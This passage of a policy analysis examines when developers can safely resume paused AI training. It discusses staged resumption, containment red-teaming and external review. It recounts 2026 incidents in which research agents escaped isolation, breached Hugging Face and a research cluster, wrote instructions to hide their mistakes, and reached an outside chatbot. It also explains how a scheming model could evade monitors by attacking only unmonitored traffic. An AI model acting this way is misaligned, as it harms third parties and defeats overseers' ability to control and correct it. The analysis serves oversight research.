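Staged resumption falls between refusing to restart training on control evidence and treating one control result as permission for a whole run. The developer trains up to a stated ceiling, tests again at checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the run), and stops if any listed event occurs. The developer has to justify only the next stage of training, without claiming that today's safeguards would hold against the model at the end of the run.

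Before restarting, the developer would record the ceilings, the monitoring floor and the events that would stop the run. It would then train to a point safely below the nearest ceiling, freeze a checkpoint and measure its best performance. The red team would attack the safeguards again, and someone outside the training team would decide whether the run could continue.

Repeating the test with the same red team can't raise the ceiling, because the ceiling is the red team's ability minus the margin. If the same people fail again, the developer learns that the safeguards haven't deteriorated, but nothing about how they would perform against a stronger attacker. To raise the ceiling, the developer has to strengthen the red team at each stage with more time, more skilled people or newer AI systems. OpenAI's guidelines recommend repeatedly attacking the containment with checkpoints from frontier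 runs, subject to a safety analysis, and by November 2026 OpenAI was continuously testing its containment with teams of its strongest models. Those attacks find flaws, though a scheming checkpoint could still deliberately underperform.

Events that stop the run might include:

- the model reaching the ceiling for any skill
- monitors catching fewer planted violations than the floor requires
- the model recognising tests more often than a level fixed in advance
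- a red team getting through, or a serious alarm that nobody can explain within a set time.

OpenAI's 2026 practice includes versions of several of these. Its guidelines call for thresholds on test recognition that block a run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the concern involves a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI could stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

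The stop is quick, but up to an hour might pass before anyone orders it, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. For the most dangerous actions, an automatic pause seems better, and the September guidelines suggest one, though false alarms would then interrupt training more often. OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this scale also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

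The right spacing between checkpoints depends on how suddenly a skill can appear. The forum post *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training computation. If a developer tests each time the computation doubles, at least two tests will fall within a fivefold increase, but if it tests only at each fourfold increase, most of the change could happen between two tests. The post argues that the risk could plausibly change over a threefold increase or less, which favours the shorter interval.

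Calendar time and product releases are worse guides to when a control evaluation should be repeated. After AISI had tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint completed two simulated attacks, "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A regulator who asked for a new control evaluation only when a company announced a new model would have missed this change.

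Frequent testing slows training. A developer that retests every 5 points on the Epoch index has to test three times to gain 15 points, which adds six weeks to about a year of training if each test takes two weeks. Testing every 1.25 points would allow a smaller margin for growth but would add 24 weeks, so most developers would probably prefer a wider margin and fewer tests. They could also run simple automated checks continuously and save the full red-team exercise for the larger steps.

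If a training run is split into stages and the first caught attempt ends the whole run, the chance that a scheming model succeeds can't exceed the figure for the worst stage. For example, if s/(s + d) is 0.1 per cent in the first stage, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, the risk over all three is at most 0.4 per cent. The last stage will usually be the worst, since the model is then most capable and perhaps hardest to monitor. If the developer instead fixes the weakness after each caught attempt and continues with the same model, this limit no longer applies and the risks accumulate across stages.

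A checkpoint test can detect that a model has crossed a ceiling only after the fact. By then the more dangerous model already exists on the company's computers, and the company has been relying on safeguards without knowing whether they were adequate for it. The margin has to cover this period, but a sudden enough jump in capability would exceed any margin that left useful room to train. MIRI's researchers would say this is how a developer would miss the last safe step.

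By the fourth checkpoint the company has a nearly finished model, so small breaches of the ceiling will look forgivable, and staged resumption could turn into a series of extensions. Setting the ceilings and triggers before the restart helps prevent this, as does giving the decision to someone with no stake in the run. With both conditions in place, staged resumption is the most defensible form of the control criterion because it relies least on any single result.

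### Models far beyond human ability

The red team consists of people and the AI systems they trust, so its ability has a limit, and at some point it can no longer keep ahead of more capable models. The ceiling lies below that limit by the margin. A system far more capable than both the people and their trusted AI systems would be above any ceiling that a developer could support with a test.

One way round this would be to extrapolate. Suppose safeguards fail against 0.1 per cent of attacks by a red team that scores 80, 0.2 per cent at 90 and 0.4 per cent at 100. If the rate keeps doubling every 10 points, it will be 0.8 per cent at 110, which might be acceptable, and about 13 per cent at 150, which would not be. But a single method of attack that no red team scoring 100 could conceive of might raise the rate at 150 to nearly 100 per cent, and tests at lower levels would not reveal it. Extrapolation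 might justify going slightly beyond the strongest red team's score, but it is a weak basis for going much further.

Strict containment could also block some attacks however capable the model is, but it would leave a risk from the outputs people use. A model on a computer with no connection to anything can't break into another company's network. Somebody still has to read its output to know whether training is working, and the developer is building the model to use what it produces. A much more capable model could cause harm through the advice people follow or the code they run. Tighter limits on output would reduce both this risk and the model's value, and people might not recognise which outputs were dangerous.

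AISI likewise considers existing control methods insufficient for systems whose ability to scheme is vastly above that of humans, and says that controlling them effectively would require fundamental research breakthroughs. This view carries some weight because the institute develops control methods itself and is otherwise optimistic that they can reduce risk without such breakthroughs. A future method might provide guarantees that don't depend on outwitting the model, but a developer can't count that possibility as evidence when it asks to resume training.

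## How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted training in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing after AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, such as breaking into other organisations' computers. These pauses are the closest thing so far to real trials of control as a condition for ending a pause, but the match is imperfect because nobody had found that a model was scheming.

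OpenAI knew of some concealment by its models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six cases of unexpected model behaviour that the company disclosed in September. In one, discovered on 9 July during training of the GPT-5.6 series, copies of a model had written instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. Hiding a mistake is not enough to count as scheming, and OpenAI gave other reasons for its pauses.

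### The rules in force beforehand

OpenAI's rules already allowed for control evidence. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists claims that can support an argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Two of them, system oversight and system architecture, roughly match monitoring and containment. Others concern the model itself, such as whether it reliably follows instructions. Control can therefore form part of OpenAI's argument, but the framework does not specify how strong control must be to suffice on its own.

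According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to pause development of any model that reached the Critical threshold, so that it had time to develop further safeguards. This rule depends on what a model can do, so it applies whether or not anyone suspects the model of scheming.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company "dialed back that language". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A control evaluation doesn't measure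 that lead. Under this policy, Anthropic could continue even if a red team defeated its safeguards, as long as its rivals were close behind.

### The July break-in

The attack on Hugging Face followed weeks of smaller breaches. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many training environments, agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another, but they gained both by misusing a shared internal service. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

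That incident began when heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. The company then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. On 8 July, the day OpenAI says it finished the rebuild, agents regained internet access by another route and set up a new message board.

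The first restart of the summer failed almost immediately. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about without understanding how its agents had been using them, and the rebuilt service had other flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. An exit criterion that requires only repairing whatever went wrong last time would have allowed this restart.

On 10 July an agent found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, while others argued over particular tactics. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access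 to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the following day.

The test gave the agents reasons to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation, and in some comparisons the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI believes that its product safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, it had effective safeguards in July but hadn't installed them where the agents were working. A control evaluation of the product would have made the research computers seem safer than they were, so a test meant to support a training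 restart has to use the safeguards that will be in place during training.

Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running during these evaluations either. The evaluations therefore relied on containment alone, and the incident is poor evidence of how well containment and monitoring work together.

### Two weeks without training for release

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated computers for training runs, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Staff reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. Some training of Astra-class models continued between 20 July and 6 August, but most of it, measured by computing power, tested the new safeguards. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development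 over safety.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent. The other reason for the safeguards was Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might reach the Critical level.

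OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how narrow the restriction was. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI observes that researchers found other uses for the computing power, and the rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

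A pause that lets staff keep working with other models is less disruptive, so it is easier to maintain. It also slows the company less, and its value depends on restricting the right models. If the unrestricted models might also be scheming, moving work to them moves some of the risk too.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay, and that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. This would make meeting those bars the condition for resuming training, but it leaves open how high they should be. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remarks, cautioned that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

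### The large run restarts

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. On 18 August the company said it was using smaller runs and evaluations to assess how the model behaved, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company delayed its larger runs while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment, and that the new requirements were in place.

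OpenAI had made the restart conditional on more evidence of alignment, but it justified restarting by the state of the training environment. It may well have gathered the alignment evidence too. The post contains some, but as part of the case for releasing Astra, and the large run was meant to produce future versions of the model. OpenAI did not say which of these results, if any, counted towards the restart, or what result would have kept the run on hold.

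One alignment test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack to measure whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried. Another test began just after an automated reviewer had refused an action the model requested, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

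Sol's failures show that the first test can expose a badly behaved model. Astra's clean record is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had been training its models against this kind of behaviour and Apollo Research found that Astra recognised tests so often that good results meant little. The most likely interpretation is that Astra was less prone to repeat what happened in July.

OpenAI itself decided to restart training. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that external advisers took part in the company's review of the July attack, which its Safety and Security Committee oversaw, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings. METR and Redwood Research ran a separate inquiry, but METR says it dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July. None of these inquiries assessed whether the new run was safe. OpenAI had also recently lost several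 people who might have challenged such a decision from inside, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

### The escape of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. The models instead practised browsing and using applications in what the company calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a chatbot outside the company.

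The escape happened on 20 September, according to OpenAI's statement, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). That date fits the length of the pause, which ended on 1 October and lasted 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) both wrongly give the date as 2 September.

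This time, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it ought to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

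A control evaluation could easily have scored this attempt as caught after 15 minutes. However, the formula for a model's chance of succeeding before anyone catches it counts an attempt as caught only if people then stop the model. OpenAI's model kept running for more than two hours while someone was looking at a correct alarm. A useful test therefore has to include the staff and the shutdown procedure, and it should measure the time until the model stops.

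OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This is a kind of exit criterion, but OpenAI itself decides when it has been met.

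### A safety case for each run

On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published the alignment training, containment and monitoring practices it thinks a safety case for a reinforcement learning run should cover. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to help clean their training data so that cheating does not earn rewards, and would penalise models that try to exploit their test environments.

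To test containment, developers would attack every service a model could reach during training, including the stored copy of the web. They would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them. This second measure is cheap and particularly relevant to scheming, because investigators can't learn much from records that the suspected model could have changed.

OpenAI said the practices reflected what it had learned so far, that it expected to revise them, and that it was still working on a framework to codify them. The practices cover only the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI restarted training two days after publishing them.

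By November, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI required researchers to link every research job involving AI agents to an approved safety case. OpenAI said on 23 October that large-scale red-teaming had become part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can go ahead. An approved safety case is a more definite condition than a feeling of confidence, but how demanding it is depends on which safety cases the approver is willing to reject.

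### Restarting offline

The teams of agents that attacked OpenAI's research environments before the October restart ran on its models with the strongest cyber skills. OpenAI had already cut down the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but had kept a few for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also broke out of the virtual machines that separate an agent from the underlying computer, and communicated across barriers meant to separate them.

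OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported flaws to the relevant suppliers. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, still without live internet access.

According to the company's own summary, quoted in The Tribune, the exercise found no way onto the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from the monitors. There could still be routes that are hard to use, or easy ones that the monitors can detect. Difficulty offers little reassurance, because the models are improving at exactly this kind of work. With the detectable routes, safety depends on someone stopping the run in time, and in September nobody did so for two and a half hours.

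The statement of 23 October omits how many attacks the agents attempted and how many succeeded, so an outsider can't use it to estimate a failure rate. It also doesn't mention a fresh team attacking the repaired version before the restart. OpenAI has since set aside substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences, but these would find remaining flaws after training had already resumed.

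OpenAI's standard for containment is more encouraging. OpenAI, as quoted by IANS, says the infrastructure must enforce the limits "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". A company that takes this seriously has to design for a hostile model, whatever it believes about its own model.

Isolation is burdensome, which helps explain why OpenAI had not imposed it earlier. The Greek site InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that training needs access to many tools and resources, while thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments that need protecting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that a stricter form of isolation, cutting AI data centres off from the internet, would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit justified the burden for a company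 acting alone. OpenAI's offline world avoids some of this burden because it cuts off the models and lets the researchers stay where they are, but the red team has to test every remaining connection.

OpenAI also says it will keep live internet access out of frontier training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those improvements.

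### Replays and the 35-second stop

OpenAI tested whether its new monitoring system would have caught the July attack by running the recorded activity through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated computers and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken two and a half hours to shut everything down, as they did in September, they would have finished more than a day before the breach.

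That is a wide margin, but the test favoured the monitor. OpenAI had studied the attack closely and used what it learned to improve its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, so the new monitor should do well on a recording of that attack. The agents in the recording also couldn't change their plans to avoid the new monitor, as a red team would.

OpenAI had used the same method before restoring its staff's access to the model built for long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with its new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity.

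In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised OpenAI for stopping and for its candour. He accepts control as one layer of defence among several, but rejects relying in the medium or long term on catching a model each time it tries to get round its restrictions, because the model will get better at evading them. He thinks using such incidents to find the underlying problem can work, but that patching one symptom after another amounts to sitting on a time bomb. The sequence of escape, repair and further escape between May and September lends his warning some support, although the September escape did far less damage and OpenAI noticed it much sooner.

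To deal with the slow shutdown, OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Each research job has an identity number, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws permission, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The cutoff does not depend on the job's own code, and if Control Room fails, every job loses access.

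Control Room shortens the time between the decision to stop a run and the run stopping. In September it would have helped only after someone had made that decision, and part of the delay came from confusion over it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. A regulator judging a restart would want all of this information, as well as unannounced drills timed from the first unauthorised action.

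### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic's models had also gone beyond their tests. At the end of July, the company disclosed that three of them had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement.

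An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with. A developer can pause the risky environments and continue training in others, such as mathematics problems that need no outside connection, while engineers rebuild the paused ones. This makes sense for a model that misbehaves when it has dangerous tools and impossible tasks. It works less well for a pause over scheming, because a model with a hidden goal would have that goal in every environment, and practice in the harmless ones would still make it more capable.

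Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge, so a company may pause even when no rule requires it to. But without a prior commitment, no one has a standard for checking the decision to resume. The terms for returning Anthropic's environments to training are less well documented than OpenAI's, so the episode is a poor guide to what evidence Anthropic would accept.

### How much rested on control

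The main cases compare as follows. The first two concern internal use and testing, and the others concern training.

| What resumed | Trigger | Evidence required | Who judged it | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model, by 20 July | Unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had missed | New evaluations, better alignment on long tasks, monitoring checked by replay | OpenAI | An account of the failures and the replay |
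| OpenAI's cyber evaluations, early July | Outage and unauthorised access | Repair of known flaws | OpenAI | A timeline and technical report in August |
| OpenAI's largest training run, 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | New safety and security requirements, with more alignment evidence promised beforehand | OpenAI | The new requirements and Astra's test results, but no pass mark |
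| OpenAI's frontier training, 1 October | Escape of 20 September | Stronger containment after red-teaming and repairs | OpenAI | Types of flaw found and a summary three weeks later, but no failure rate |
| Anthropic's higher-risk environments, after several weeks | Apparently, unauthorised actions in tests | Little public detail | Anthropic | A post on 31 August |

The October restart comes closest to the control criterion. OpenAI stopped because containment had failed. It then attacked and repaired its containment, and gave the stronger containment as its reason for resuming. Its 23 October statement does not depend on the models having good aims. The August restart is harder to classify, because OpenAI asked for alignment evidence beforehand but then gave security reasons for its decision.

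On 18 November OpenAI explained its reasoning. During training, it relies heavily on security and isolation because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As a model moves towards wider use, the company relies more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system. It also warned against relying on isolation alone, a lesson it drew from the Hugging Face attack. A safety review takes place between stages. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

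OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra the same way. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Better containment was enough for OpenAI to resume frontier training within days of that report.

Control was still not the only condition. By October OpenAI was already requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it thought its alignment work was going well when it restarted. A month earlier, it had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Executives who believe their models are mostly aligned may accept a fairly weak control result because they don't expect the controls to be tested hard. The same executives might demand far more if they thought there was an even chance the model was scheming, but no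 company faced that decision in 2026.

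## Whether outsiders can check a company's result

OpenAI decided for itself in 2026 whether its safeguards were good enough for training to resume. A company working under a control criterion would face the same conflict of interest at each step, as it chose the harms to test, hired the red team and decided which attacks counted. Small decisions can change the result. Suppose a red team succeeds in three of 300 attempts, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate at about 2.6 per cent. If the company excludes all three successes on the grounds that they relied on unrealistic advantages, the bound falls to about 1 per cent.

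Those rulings might be right, but someone who sees only the final figure can't tell. The result can be too favourable even if nobody is dishonest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) warns that confirmation bias, as well as conflicting incentives, can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

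If a company published all its evidence, anyone could check it. But a full description of the monitoring would help an attacker evade that monitoring, and the description might end up in a model's training data. Companies also want to keep details of their training methods and computing power secret from competitors. Someone therefore has to examine the secret evidence and vouch for it, and everyone else needs a reason to believe that person.

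### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documentation, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. The two worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the premises.

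The evaluators found several flaws that were new to OpenAI. The company says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published a summary on 22 October.

Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, quotes METR's view that the monitoring must withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents. Control evaluations apply the same standard. But the pilot's published aims did not include estimating how often such attacks would succeed, so the pilot can't provide the failure rate needed for an exit criterion.

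According to the broadcaster CNA, about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026) writes in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that this range applies only to traffic through one interface and could be wrong in either direction, and that 99.2 per cent of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. Neither figure measures how much misbehaviour the monitors would recognise in the traffic they cover.

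A gap in coverage matters more if the model can find it. In the earlier example, where each attack had a 1 per cent chance of success and people caught half of all attempts, the model's chance of eventually succeeding was about 2 per cent. If a quarter of the traffic is unmonitored and attacks are spread evenly across all traffic, people catch 37.5 per cent of attempts, and the model's chance rises only to 2.6 per cent. Control evaluators, however, assume that the model looks for weak points. If it could confine its attacks to unmonitored traffic, nobody would notice the failed ones and it could keep trying until one succeeded, so 94 per cent coverage would be little better than 75 per cent.

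A company's claim that its monitors catch half of all attacks therefore applies only to the traffic they cover. For the rest, it has to show that containment would hold without monitoring, that the agents have no tools that could do serious harm, or that a model couldn't discover which traffic is unmonitored. The third would be hard to rely on after July, given how much OpenAI's agents had worked out about the company's shared services. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring during the pilot, so coverage may well have improved by the October restart, but the evaluators did not assess those changes.

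GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish a few figures which would let outsiders judge such systems:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of simulated attacks that the system sends to a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the delay between an attack and its detection.

Multiplying the share of outputs monitored, the share of simulated attacks sent to a reviewer and the share of those escalated gives a rough detection rate. With figures of 94, 80 and 90 per cent, a company would detect about 68 per cent of attacks spread evenly across its outputs. If it monitored only 75 per cent of outputs, the rate would be 54 per cent. GovAI, a policy research organisation, adds that the simulated attacks have to resemble real ones for the estimates to mean much. A competitor would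 learn little from these overall figures, and an attacker couldn't use them to find the gaps.

Only OpenAI received the evaluators' full 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, which they could not independently disclose. By contrast, METR's earlier review of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator could reasonably require such a statement, since it reveals no secrets. METR and Redwood Research say they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

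### The review of Google DeepMind's argument

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a review of the 2025 paper in which Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little access to Google DeepMind, though the company clarified the paper's main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

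Phuong and colleagues had reasoned that severe harm would require both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacked at least one.

The reviewers found the first step unproven. It assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it. Phuong and colleagues say they support this premise with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated 2 billion dollars or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost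 the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, ordinary checks failed and someone with access to a powerful system caused harm without any stealth.

CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples because Knight Capital lost less than a billion dollars, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind could also object that both were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But if ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change that nobody was trying to hide, they seem a weak basis for assuming that only an exceptionally stealthy saboteur could get past them.

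On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show these skills on the tasks it was given. They saw only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the skills that would matter in real use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging.

The main claim was also too vague to check. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included the tools it might use. They said the argument covered internal deployment, which could mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research. That affects how much to blame Phuong and colleagues, because the reviewers held the argument to the standard for a high-stakes decision and deliberately tried to show that the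 system was unsafe. Exploratory research would probably fall short of that standard, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

A claim that containment and monitoring held could similarly go beyond its evidence. If the red team tried only to steal the model's files, from one research cluster, over two weeks, the company has not shown that its safeguards hold in general. A reviewer could notice this from a good description of the test without seeing anything secret. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system might cause harm before reading the developer's account, so that the developer's list doesn't limit what they look for. They want evidence about how the organisation works as well as about its product, which for a control result would include who answers an alarm at night and whether that person may stop a run.

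The review took about four person-months and covered only one round of criticism. Six people working full time would have needed about three weeks, which is longer than either OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer or its 11-day pause in September. Closer contact could save time, since reviewers who can question the developer might reject a weak argument early and ask for whatever is missing. A company could also have outsiders review its argument before any pause, leaving only the new test results to check when it wants to restart.

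### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A control result is mainly about those procedures and controls, so an outsider has to see them in operation to check it.

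In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give them "employee-like access" too. So far, the two companies have delivered rather different things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

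OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. The assignments and their main limits compare with Anthropic's as follows.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | No customer data or privileged legal exchanges, and normally no model architecture |
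| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the companies have not settled the scope of a second test of monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether monitors would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff the team may talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
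| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

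Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they think the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry and know how such arrangements work. The criticism of access is hard to answer, because an employee, in the ordinary sense of the word, can talk to colleagues without prior approval.

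For a control criterion, what outsiders examine matters even more than how much access they get. As OpenAI describes them, none of its four assignments includes an attack on containment, although stronger containment was its reason for restarting in October. The second test of its monitoring would be the most relevant, but OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on it.

### The right to publish

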